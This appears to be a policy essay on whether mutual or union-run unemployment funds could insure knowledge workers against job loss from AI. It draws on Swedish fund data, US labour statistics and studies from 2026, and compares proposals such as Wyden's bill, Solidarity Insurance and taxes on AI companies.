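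In Finland, an independent fund called YTK has sold unemployment insurance without requiring union membership since the early 1990s. Workers who joined it could keep the subsidised benefit without paying union dues. The economists Petri Böckerman and Roope Uusitalo attributed most of the fall in Finnish union membership after 1993 to YTK, which is now the country's largest unemployment fund.

Right-wing governments have an interest in loosening a system that recruits for the unions. Bandau (2018) finds that Sweden's made the funds more expensive, while Denmark's allowed them from 2002 to recruit across occupations and compete with one another. The Danish approach kept insurance affordable, so it probably did less harm to workers who needed it.

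### Do claims on the funds show the effect of AI?

No Nordic fund appears to have published figures that attribute its members' claims to AI. The Swedish graduate fund reports claims by union, county and length of unemployment, but not by occupation or cause. Its programmers and translators are spread among several unions, and many belong to none.

An average of 18,700 of the fund's members were unemployed each month in 2025, the highest number in twenty years and 17% more than in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The rise then stopped, and in June 2026 the number was 18,163, slightly lower than a year earlier, although the fund had gained 24,500 members. The share of members drawing benefit rose from 1.1% to 1.2% in the engineers' union and stayed at 2% in DIK, a union for people in culture and communication. There is no sign in these figures that AI was putting large numbers of graduates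 out of work by then.

The evidence from other white-collar funds is also mixed. Between December 2024 and December 2025, unemployment rose in only two Swedish funds, both white-collar. One covers finance and insurance staff. The other, where 4.9% of members were unemployed, belongs to Unionen, the largest union for private-sector office workers. The journalists' fund had a similar rate, 5%, but its rate had fallen over the year.

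Data on the whole labour market suggest a stronger connection. *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* (Farrahi and Enfeldt, 2026) presents an analysis by LO, the blue-collar confederation, of 369 occupations. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and July 2026, the number of people registered as unemployed rose by 45% in white-collar occupations and fell by 6% in blue-collar ones. In earlier downturns, blue-collar workers had suffered most. The researchers also divided the occupations into four groups by how far AI's abilities overlap with the work. White-collar unemployment rose by 10% in the group with the second-lowest overlap, 41% in the second-highest and 47% in the highest.

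Farrahi and Enfeldt warn that this does not prove AI was responsible, because interest rates rose and the economy weakened over the same years. The small difference between the two most exposed groups is another reason for caution, since a large direct effect should have made it larger. The figures count unemployed people, so a growing occupation could have more of them without a higher unemployment rate.

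AI may have had so little visible effect on the funds partly because employers are reducing staff without dismissing anyone. They stop hiring and do not replace people who retire, which Unionen calls "silent layoffs", according to Kollega's *Unionen* (2026), an article in the union's own magazine. In a survey of 468 of Unionen's workplace branches, 83% said their employer had introduced AI, and 42% of those said it had affected how many staff were needed. The six office occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service and payroll staff, shrank by 13%, from 113,600 people in 2023 to 98,500 in 2025, after shrinking by about 1% a year between 2017 and 2022. However, the number of software developers grew over the same period, and the statistics do not show why any of these numbers changed.

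Hiring freezes mostly hurt people looking for their first job. Kollega's *Sofija har sökt 700 jobb* (2026) describes an assistant nurse who retrained as a software developer, applied for 700 to 800 jobs and went back to care work in 2024. She blames the weak economy first and AI second. Almega, an employers' organisation, calculates that output in the Swedish IT sector grew by 30% in three years while its workforce shrank by 3%, and attributes this to AI. An economist at a trade union think tank suggests two other explanations: technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work favours experienced workers.

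A fund does little for people in this position, because it insures earnings that a new graduate may never have had. Under the current rules, a student who hasn't earned SEK 11,000 a month for at least four months in the past year normally gets nothing when she finishes her course, even if she has paid her fund fees throughout. In 2025, about one in six potentially eligible unemployed people aged 18 to 24 received benefit, compared with 58% of those over 60.

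## How does AI displacement compare with the risks the old funds carried?

In late 2026, overall unemployment in the United States was low, but young people were finding it harder to get into the occupations most exposed to AI. A fund for knowledge workers would have had few claims to pay that year. It could not have counted on claims staying low, because AI is improving quickly and displacement differs from the sickness and slumps that the old funds insured.

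### American jobs at the end of 2026

In the year to November 2026, the US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0%, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). New applications for unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest level in decades (Horsley and Martin, 2026, *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added*).

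However, employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the lower unemployment rate to a shrinking labour force, which lost 178,000 people in November and a million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by about as much, so the number with jobs barely changed. Carbonaro quotes an economist who points to ageing and immigration, but some people may have given up looking for work.

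Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the layoffs that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The number they attribute to AI swings wildly:

| Month | Announced job cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 142 |
| May 2026 | 38,579 |
| October 2026 | 1,265 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 |

The first figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), the second from CME Group (2026), and the last two from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts, about a fifth of the total and more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) shows that announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% over the same period. Even if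 AI had caused all 142,393 cuts, they would equal only about 2% of the number of people unemployed in November.

November was unusual because consumer goods companies and insurers cited AI as a reason for job cuts, after technology companies had done so for most of the year. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record, and employment in the industry had fallen for thirteen months in a row. Insurers employ many office workers, so this may be an early sign of wider displacement. But one month of announcements is weak evidence, and some of the cuts may never happen.

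In a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 (described in SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). That is less than 1% a year, which a fund could easily afford. About 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. But people may misjudge why they lost a job, and the survey could not count vacancies that employers never advertised.

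### Why studies of young workers disagree

Payroll records give the strongest evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll software company, to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 16% in relative terms, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The paper's August 2026 revision, with data on millions of workers up to June 2026, puts the gap at 19%.

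The 19% gap compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, so it is not the share of jobs that disappeared. If their employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed ones. Employers widened the gap mostly by recruiting fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they exclude technology firms or allow for higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They therefore treat it as an early warning and do not claim that AI caused it.

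*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by field of study. For those in the fields most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Other researchers have looked for an effect and not found one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They chose these months because new graduates entering the labour market normally raise the rate by almost two percentage points then. The rate did not spike compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted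 a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

Both sets of results could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job in a shop is not unemployed, but she is missing from the payroll records for programmers and probably earns less. A household survey also includes relatively few graduates of that age, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). However, figures for whole occupations can easily hide a fall in entry-level hiring.

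AI may also be affecting pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that employers changed the number of jobs but not base pay. The findings conflict less for well-paid knowledge workers, because Edlich and Slok found the wage effect mainly among low earners. If AI does lower some workers' pay without eliminating their jobs, an out-of-work benefit will not help them, just as it would not have helped hand-loom weavers.

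### How quickly AI agents are improving

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete on their own. Scale AI, a data company, built it with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The Decoder reports that the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers in fields such as software, design, architecture and data analysis. A typical project took a professional about eleven and a half hours and was worth $200. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's.

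When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. That is an increase from six of the 240 projects to about 38 in about eight months. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

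The index's scores are best read as evidence of how fast the technology is changing, which matters to a fund because its reserve takes years to build. They do not show that AI could replace 16% of freelancers, let alone 16% of office staff. Each project in the index has a clear brief and a finished product, while much of an office job is working out what needs doing and persuading other people to agree to it. A client also has to check whether the agent's work is good enough. And the index does not measure demand, which kept most compositors in the trade after the Linotype arrived.

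### How long the loss lasts and how many people it hits

A sick member usually recovered and resumed paying his dues. Nobody knows how often people displaced by AI will find comparable work, because few experienced workers have yet been displaced. Evidence from past machines is mixed. Most compositors learned the Linotype, but former telephone operators over 25 were still less likely to have a job up to ten years after their exchanges switched to dial.

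The younger women who would once have become operators found other work partly because the dial exchanges that replaced operators could not do other office jobs, such as typing letters. AI leaves fewer alternatives because a single model can write software, analyse data and draft a contract. A programmer who spends two years retraining as an analyst may find that AI has changed that occupation too. The old funds had rules for members who claimed every winter, but they had no good way to support someone who might lose two careers in ten years.

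This breadth also makes it more likely that many members will claim at the same time, and recruiting more members does little to reduce such a correlated risk. When an AI company releases a better model, employers in every city and almost every occupation can use it. Moving to another town, as tramping artisans did, would therefore help much less.

However, employers adopt new models at different speeds. Anthropic says people use AI for less than it could do partly because of legal restrictions, specialised software and the need for human checks. For instance, it had not seen anyone use Claude to authorise repeat prescriptions, although a language model could in theory speed up the task. Such delays could spread claims over several years. A recession could bunch them together again if employers adopted AI to cut costs, much as newspaper publishers rushed to install Linotypes during the depression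 of the 1890s.

### Can past claims set the price?

Friendly societies could base their dues on decades of sickness records. A fund for knowledge workers has good records of ordinary job loss, but data from 2026 would be a poor guide to the cost of covering AI displacement. If AI raises claims as suddenly as the depression of the 1890s did for the Cigar Makers, low early claims will have encouraged the fund to charge too little.

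A fund could not rely on expert forecasts, because even the people who build AI disagree about its effect on jobs. Fairlie and Wu note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected more displacement by 2026 than had occurred. A fund could misjudge both how capable AI will become and how employers will use it.

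The safest response is to promise no fixed future benefits, as craft unions did. A modern fund could review its dues and benefits every year. This would protect its solvency by making members bear the risk of a bad forecast, so to be honest, the fund would have to tell them about that risk when they joined.

### Proving the cause, and joining in time

Craft unions asked whether a man had lost his job through his own fault and whether he was looking for another. They rarely needed to know whether a machine or a slump had caused the loss. A fund that paid only for displacement by AI would have to establish the cause, which is much harder.

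Employers' statements are unreliable evidence of whether AI caused a layoff. A company may prefer to blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales or overhiring. The investor Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat, though he has a stake in the industry. If benefits depended on the cause, dismissed workers would also want the employer to name AI, and the employer would have little reason to refuse. A manager who cuts jobs by not replacing people when they leave never has to give a reason.

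*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's unemployment insurance claims to track job loss related to AI. If claims rose much faster in exposed occupations than in similar ones, AI would be a plausible explanation. But the comparison could not show whether AI caused a particular job loss, such as that of an accountant whose firm bought new software and lost a large client in the same month. Insuring all involuntary job loss, as the unions did, would be simpler, but the fund would then also have to pay for ordinary slumps.

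Workers often see displacement coming, which encourages them to put off joining a fund until then. A two-year waiting period like the Cigar Makers' would keep out many of those who expected to lose a job soon, but it would be less effective when employers announce cuts years ahead. According to *Human Resources Director*, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced in November 2026 that it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030, partly because of AI. An employee who joined a fund in January 2027 could be insured by January 2029, before the last cuts.

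The fund can at least read the same announcement and could charge that company's employees more, but this would make cover most expensive for the people who most need it. Cases are harder when only the employee knows her job is at risk, for example because her manager has asked her to write down every step of it so that an AI system can learn it.

### People who were never hired

The Linotype was hardest on older men, but with AI, experienced workers have so far mostly kept their jobs. Any losses have fallen mainly on people trying to get their first job.

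As in Sweden, a fund that insures past earnings can do little for new graduates. It could admit students and pay them a flat benefit if they found no work after graduating, but it could not easily tell whether a graduate had failed to find a job because of AI, a weak economy or a poor application. The students who expected the most difficulty finding work would also be the most eager to join.

The effect on the fund itself would be gradual. Suppose it normally recruits 100 people a year and each stays for forty years, giving it 4,000 members. If recruitment falls by a fifth, the fund will be only 5% smaller after ten years. But its members will be older on average, and if AI later starts to displace experienced workers, there will be fewer young members to help pay for their benefits. Friendly societies had the same weakness when young men stopped joining.

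### Advantages and disadvantages compared with Victorian artisans

Knowledge workers today usually earn enough to have some savings. The typical young nineteenth-century worker Boyer describes had saved only a week or two of wages. Many professionals could manage for two or three months without pay, so a fund could start paying later than the old ones did and spend its money on long spells of unemployment. Craft unions instead paid the most in the early weeks and less later.

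Most employees also have state unemployment insurance, so a fund only has to add to it. For example, if a programmer earns 6,000 a month in any currency and her state benefit is 2,000, a fund would have to pay 1,600 a month to bring her income up to 60% of her salary. Without the state benefit, it would have to pay 3,600. Freelancers often have no such insurance, although they sell the kind of project that the Remote Labor Index uses to test AI.

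Professionals also have larger fixed costs, so many could not live on the share of wages that the Engineers' benefit replaced. A third of the programmer's salary is 2,000, which would leave her 200 after a mortgage payment of 1,800. If many people in her town lost similar jobs, she might also have to sell her home at a low price.

Her bargaining position is weaker too. In most countries outside the Nordic region, few professionals in private companies belong to a union, so there is usually no standard rate to defend and no one to negotiate when an employer introduces AI. Chicago's stonecutters could shut down the city's planing machines, but an employer can now send work to an AI system or a contractor abroad within minutes, without local workers' agreement. Fairlie and Wu found weak evidence that recent graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work,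 which may mean that work that can be done from anywhere is easier to move.

### Slow, narrow and broad displacement

How well a fund would cope depends mostly on how fast displacement comes and how many occupations it reaches. Imagine a fund that pays half of a member's salary while she is out of work. It could insure one occupation, or ten occupations of equal size and pay. If working members cover the whole cost, their dues would be:

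| Scenario | Members drawing benefit | Dues if the fund covers only the worst-hit occupation | Dues if it covers all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% in every occupation | 0.5% of pay | 0.5% of pay |
| Fast but narrow | 30% in one occupation, 1% in the other nine | 21% | 2% |
| Fast and broad | 30% in every occupation | 21% | 21% |

The slow scenario fits what had happened to experienced workers by November 2026. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs. Employers would then shrink their staff largely by not replacing people who leave. Almost every feature of the old funds would work under these conditions. Dues would cover claims, the fund could build a reserve, and a register of vacancies would help members because there would still be jobs to list. The fund would mostly fail people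 who had never got into the occupation.

In the fast but narrow scenario, AI might replace much of one occupation, such as translation, while most others kept hiring. A translators' fund would be in the same position as a fund whose trade had been mechanized. It would need a fifth of its working members' pay, which it could hardly ask for. A mixed fund could manage. If it had charged 1% of pay through ten slow years and saved the surplus, its reserve would cover the shortfall for almost five years. That assumes members in safer occupations stay, which they generally refused to do in the voluntary town funds of the 1890s. It also assumes that AI affects one occupation at a time. If it hit three at once, dues would have to exceed 5% of pay.

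A time limit on benefits would keep the mixed fund solvent, but a translator might need more than a few months to start another career. Help changing occupations would be more useful to her than a list of translation jobs, and it could succeed because other employers would be hiring.

If displacement were fast and broad, drawing members from many occupations would no longer protect the fund, and the same ten years of savings would last about four months. Job registers and retraining would do little in a market with few vacancies. The fund could survive by cutting benefits, but if it kept dues at 1% of pay, each claimant would get only about 2.3% of her former salary. To pay a useful benefit, it would need outside money, from taxes or a levy on the companies that gained from AI. It could still check claims and pay benefits, as British unions did for the state after 1911 and Nordic funds do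 today.

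## What could a collective fund for knowledge workers do today?

Imagine a voluntary fund whose members each earn $80,000 a year. It replaces half of a member's pay for six months after she loses her job, so a claim costs $20,000. The figures below are illustrative. They leave out running costs, state benefits and any reserve, and they assume that a member who claims pays no dues that year. By the same formula that set union contributions in a slump, each working member would pay:

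| Share of members claiming | Length of claim | Cost to each working member | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Six months | $619 | 0.8% |
| 15% | Six months | $3,529 | 4.4% |
| 15% | One year | $7,059 | 8.8% |

Most professionals could afford $619 a year. In a year when 15% of members claimed, unemployment benefits alone would cost members a larger share of their wages than the Victorian Engineers paid for all their benefits, which was about 3%. Working members would also have to pay this just as they began to fear for their own jobs.

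Some members would leave a voluntary fund. Suppose 150 of a fund's 1,000 members claim for six months, but 300 members in the safest jobs resign before the fund collects its dues. The remaining 550 would each have to pay $5,455 instead of $3,529, and the higher dues would lead more of them to leave.

A reserve would help only a little. If the fund charged $1,000 a year and 3% of its members claimed, it would add $370,000 to the reserve each year. A single year with 15% claiming would leave it $2.15 million short, which is nearly six years of savings. The fund could therefore offer half pay for ordinary job losses, but it could not guarantee it if AI displaced many members at once.

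Public insurance makes a private fund much cheaper. Suppose the state pays an unemployed member 30% of her salary, about $460 a week, and does not deduct what she gets from the fund. The fund then has to add only 20% of her salary to bring her up to half pay. With 3% of members claiming for six months, dues fall from $619 to $247. But American state benefits normally last six months at most. If 15% of members were out of work for a year, the fund would have to cover all of the half pay once state benefits ended, and dues would reach $4,941. If the state paid for the full year, dues would be $2,824.

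### The Wyden bill

The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from October 2026, would lengthen public benefits in this way. Its main sponsor is Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee. American states run their own unemployment insurance under federal rules, so benefits vary widely. The bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. Weekly benefits would be at least 75% of a worker's average pay in her best recent quarter, up to a state maximum no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

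The maximum would limit benefits most for well-paid workers. Someone on $80,000 earns about $1,538 a week, and 75% of that is $1,154. If the average weekly wage in her state were $1,400, the state could cap her benefit at $933, or 61% of her pay. A colleague on $160,000 would get the same $933, only 30% of her pay. A private fund would therefore be most useful to high earners, as is the income insurance that Swedish unions sell.

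Under Wyden's bill, benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The federal government would pay for the extension, so it would bear the correlated losses that ruined many union funds. Congress would also have set the terms in advance. According to NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, Congress had to create three new programmes when the pandemic began, while claims were already surging, and state agencies ran them with antiquated technology and too few staff. NELP, a workers' rights group, has endorsed the bill, but its account of the delays strongly supports automatic rules regardless of who writes them.

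The 8.5% threshold suits a recession better than job losses in a few occupations. National unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Reaching 8.5% would take nearly eight million more unemployed people. A million displaced office workers would raise the rate only to about 4.6%, so they could be out of work for a year without triggering the longer benefit.

For them the bill has a separate programme, Transition Wages, which would support people displaced by technological change while they retrain. Blake describes up to 26 additional weeks of support, and cites a report in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, that income support could last up to two years. The support would give a translator time to learn another occupation, but officials would have to decide whether technology had displaced her, which is often hard to prove.

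The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). If the allowance covered new graduates too, it would reach the group that AI seems to have hurt most so far.

Republicans controlled the Senate when Wyden released the bill, and it had little chance of passing. *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families* (Harris, 2026) reports that Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Wyden will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump could still veto it.

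### Does AI need its own programme?

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, published *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* two days before Wyden's bill. The plan focuses on people who lose their jobs, whatever the reason. It calls for larger and longer unemployment benefits, with wider eligibility and the same rules in every state. It also proposes changing employers' incentives. American employers usually pay more unemployment tax after their former workers claim benefits, which gives them a reason to contest claims.

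The institute doubts that a programme only for workers displaced by AI would work well, because someone would have to define who was eligible and Congress might let the programme expire. Craft unions avoided disputes over why a member had lost work by covering unemployment caused by both slumps and machines.

Ordinary unemployment insurance also has limits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that it ties benefits to past wages and replaces only part of them. It suits the many people who will soon find similar work. Edwards (2026) notes that half of unemployed American workers find a job within three months, but adds that the United States has no programme for long-term unemployment. Congress could create one for everyone still out of work after six months, whatever the cause. Displaced workers would then get help without having to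 prove that AI displaced them, though some people would search less hard for work if they knew the money would continue.

In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, the economist Robert Litan (2026) proposes insurance that covers the change of jobs itself. He presents it as a new way to protect workers from AI disruption and sets out what it would cost. In 2001, he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance for displaced workers whose new jobs paid less than their old ones. It would pay half the difference, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after the worker lost the old job. A programmer who went from $80,000 to $64,000 would get $8,000 a year.

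Wage insurance pays people who accept lower-paid work, whereas the Engineers' fund helped members refuse work below the standard rate. It gets people back to work sooner and costs nothing while they are still looking. But it might also help employers fill jobs at lower wages, and it does not help people who cannot find any job. A union defending a standard rate would have good reason to dislike it. It makes more sense for professionals who have no such rate and are changing occupation anyway.

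### Solidarity Insurance

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a professor of government at Columbia University, wants unions to run part of the public system. Under his plan, called Solidarity Insurance, unions and worker centres, which help non-union workers, could open "worker choice" funds alongside the state ones once the government had certified them. These funds would pay benefits, match people with vacancies and arrange retraining.

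Employers and workers would finance the funds through payroll contributions, along with a federal subsidy. A worker who lost her job could choose between the state's fund and a union's. If she chose the union's, the state would transfer enough money to cover her benefits. The union's fund could accept people who had already lost their jobs because everyone would have been contributing from their wages. A private fund without those contributions would soon go bankrupt if it did the same.

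Compulsory contributions would stop people in safe jobs from leaving the fund, and public money would cover the shortfall in a bad year. The plan would also avoid the worst flaw of Britain's approved societies, which competed for healthy members because they kept any surplus. Each fund would receive exactly what it pays out, so it would gain nothing by attracting people who find work quickly.

But the fund also loses nothing by approving a doubtful claim, whereas unions in Ghent had their own money at stake. Congress could restore some of the incentive to check claims by making each fund pay, say, 5% of benefits from its own money. A $12,000 claim would then cost the fund $600. This would again give the fund a reason to prefer members who were unlikely to claim, so the share would have to be small and public auditors would still have to inspect claims.

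*Solidarity Insurance*, a version of the plan from the Political Economy Research Institute (PERI) at the University of Massachusetts, has more detail on benefits and costs. Benefits would replace 60% of previous wages for at least six months and rise automatically in a downturn. They would cover independent contractors and people entering the labour market for the first time, whom the old union funds left out. A worker could also claim if she quit because AI had made her job substantially worse.

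Based on estimates for similar reforms, PERI expects employers' average contribution to rise from about 0.6% of wages to about 2% in a growing economy. At those rates, the contribution for a worker earning $80,000 would rise from $480 to $1,600. These figures don't cover a slump or mass displacement, when claims would rise and payrolls would shrink. For displacement, PERI proposes an additional benefit funded by taxes on AI platforms.

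Some practical evidence supports the plan. In a Maine pilot, the state Department of Labor paid unions and other worker organisations to help unemployed people apply for benefits. In *A Solidarity Net, Not a Safety Net*, Hertel-Fernandez reports from his own research that more people got benefits, faster and with less stress. This is encouraging because, by his figure, only 14% of jobless workers in the US have received unemployment insurance in recent years. But helping people apply is much easier than running a fund, and the pilot did not test whether American unions can judge claims fairly.

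PERI argues that a sympathetic president could start without new legislation by interpreting the Social Security Act to let states delegate the work to unions. A later president could reverse that interpretation, which would be a serious problem for a fund that had just hired staff and enrolled members.

### Would unions use the funds to recruit?

Hertel-Fernandez says he hopes Solidarity Insurance will help unions grow. He cites the Congress of Industrial Organizations, which in 1937 told its unions to set up committees to help unemployed workers claim benefits. In Schenectady, New York, laid-off members reported to the union's office, where staff completed their applications and followed up on delays. The federation's leaders also saw this work as a way to organise people outside the unions.

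Critics can reasonably object that someone who has just lost her income would find it hard to refuse an invitation to join. Employers would also be contributing to organisations that bargain against them. One British shipbuilder made a similar complaint about the 1911 Act. A poll by Blue Rose Research for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, found that at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides. Support might be lower if employers campaigned against it.

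The plan already partly addresses this, because a worker who distrusted unions could use the state's fund. Congress could also copy Sweden and let people join a fund without joining the union. With these protections, a union would have to recruit members by serving claimants well, which seems fair.

Even with these protections, Congress would still have to decide whether the system should pay strikers, as PERI proposes. Union members decide together to strike and all stop work at once, so strike pay subsidizes bargaining more than it insures against bad luck. Supporters reply that workers who can't afford to strike have little say over how their employer uses AI. Congress could let unions administer benefits without including strike pay.

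Union funds have also favoured insiders, as the American railway brotherhoods and the longshoremen did. A modern law could require every fund to accept all eligible workers and pay them the same basic benefit. Job matching would be harder to supervise. Union officers with ten vacancies and fifty claimants might send long-standing members first. A public register could instead offer each job to whoever had been looking longest, as some early British unions did.

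Most knowledge workers have no union. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* reports that only 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one, and that membership is especially low in the sectors most exposed to AI. American law makes this hard to change, because workers must win a majority vote in their workplace before they can have a union's benefits and services, so an individual can't opt in alone (American Compass, 2022). Solidarity Insurance would let individuals opt in, but someone would first have to build organisations that knew the job market for analysts or programmers as well as the Engineers knew theirs.

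### Charging AI companies

A fund that depends on wages loses income as jobs disappear. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* adds that AI could make this worse by leading employers to cut more jobs in a recession and rehire more slowly afterwards. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) warns that job losses would also shrink the government's tax base, and lists possible charges, including on data centres, chips and AI companies' sales.

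Several American politicians have proposed charges of this kind. Fortune (2026) describes plans by Wyden and by Senator Bernie Sanders, and *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) announces a House bill. The details of a draft by Senator Brian Schatz are less certain because they come from Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*, an investment site's summary of another outlet's report.

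| Sponsor | What the charge would fall on | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Data centre operators | Help for displaced workers |
| Casar | Large AI companies' tokens or sales | Public jobs to offset AI layoffs |
| Schatz | AI companies' revenue, at progressive rates | Retraining, with income support and health cover |
| Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a one-time 50% tax | A wealth fund that gives Americans shares in the companies |

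Senator Mark Kelly has also suggested that AI companies contribute to a fund for workers, but Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that he did not say how much they would pay. OpenAI has suggested that governments consider higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or new taxes related to automated labour.

Casar's bill ties income to displacement most directly. According to an interview on TaxProf Blog, it would tax either AI sales revenue or tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use of their models. Whichever charge was higher would apply, so that companies could not escape the tax by redefining a token. The tax would start low and increase if AI began to cause significant job losses. An article in The American Prospect recommends measuring computing power as well as tokens.

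The interviewer on TaxProf Blog objected, as many economists do, that taxing AI use discourages companies from using it even where it is valuable, while a tax on profits lets them use it freely and then collects a share of what they earn. The interviewee replied that profits may have little to do with AI, whereas AI use would grow as unemployment grew. This is a good reason to fund displaced workers with a tax on AI use, but the link between AI use and unemployment is only approximate, because AI use could also rise sharply when people find new uses for it, without anyone losing a job.

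The other charges follow displacement less closely. Data centre taxes would raise more as companies built more capacity, but an operator could build abroad and serve American customers from there. A sales tax would miss an employer that downloaded a free model and ran it on its own machines. Sanders' fund would collect its shares only once, though they would gain value if AI companies prospered. Its benefits would go to Americans generally, so a displaced translator might get no more than an employed neighbour.

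The sums needed are large but conceivable. Supporting a million displaced workers with $20,000 each would cost $20 billion. If taxable AI sales were $200 billion a year, a 10% tax would cover that, assuming sales did not fall in response. If five million people needed the same help, the rate would have to be 50%, and companies would have a strong incentive to avoid the tax.

A tax has a major advantage over the levies that musicians and miners won, because displaced workers can still vote even though they cannot strike. However, they would depend on Congress to keep the money for them, just as displaced miners depended on their fund's trustees.

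### The case for staying independent

American Compass, a conservative think tank, favours mutual protection that the government doesn't run. Its *Fund Worker-Led Benefits and Training Providers* criticises public unemployment offices as bureaucratic and unaccountable. It would let voluntary, non-political organisations controlled by workers administer benefits and training with money from employers and the government. This overlaps with Solidarity Insurance more than the politics would suggest, although the ban on political activity would exclude most American unions as they now operate.

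A fully independent fund would take no public money. Its members could design benefits for their own work, such as cover for a freelancer who had lost half her clients, and change the rules at a meeting instead of waiting for Congress. They would also be safe from some political risks. NELP reports that since the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, many states have reduced unemployment insurance payments, tightened eligibility and shortened how long benefits last.

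Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue that past public programmes to ease people into new jobs did little for them and raised costs for everyone else. They also warn that such safety nets could leave millions of workers idle. Armour's private fund had disappointing results with retraining in the 1960s too. Solon and Gramm's criticism is therefore a good reason to be sceptical of retraining, whoever provides it, but it does not show that a voluntary fund could replace a lost income.

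An independent fund is weakest when many members need help at once, because it cannot tax anyone or make the members with the safest jobs stay. It can still be worthwhile if it promises only limited help and leaves long spells of unemployment to public insurance.

### Small mutuals that exist now

Self-employed people in the Netherlands have built hundreds of small mutual aid funds called *broodfondsen*, or bread funds. Each typically has between 20 and 50 members who know one another. They save every month in individual accounts, and when a member is too ill to work, the others each give her a small amount from theirs. The gifts can continue for up to two years, but the funds do not cover members who are healthy and lose work.

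A bread fund works because its members know each other well enough to trust a claim and seldom fall ill at the same time. If a fund has forty members and a sick one receives €2,000 a month, the other 39 give about €51 each. If four are ill at once, the remaining 36 give about €222 each. If the members were all illustrators, the fund paid the same amount for lost work instead, and ten of them lost most of their work to a new image model, the other thirty would have to give about €667 a month each, and they would probably be losing clients too.

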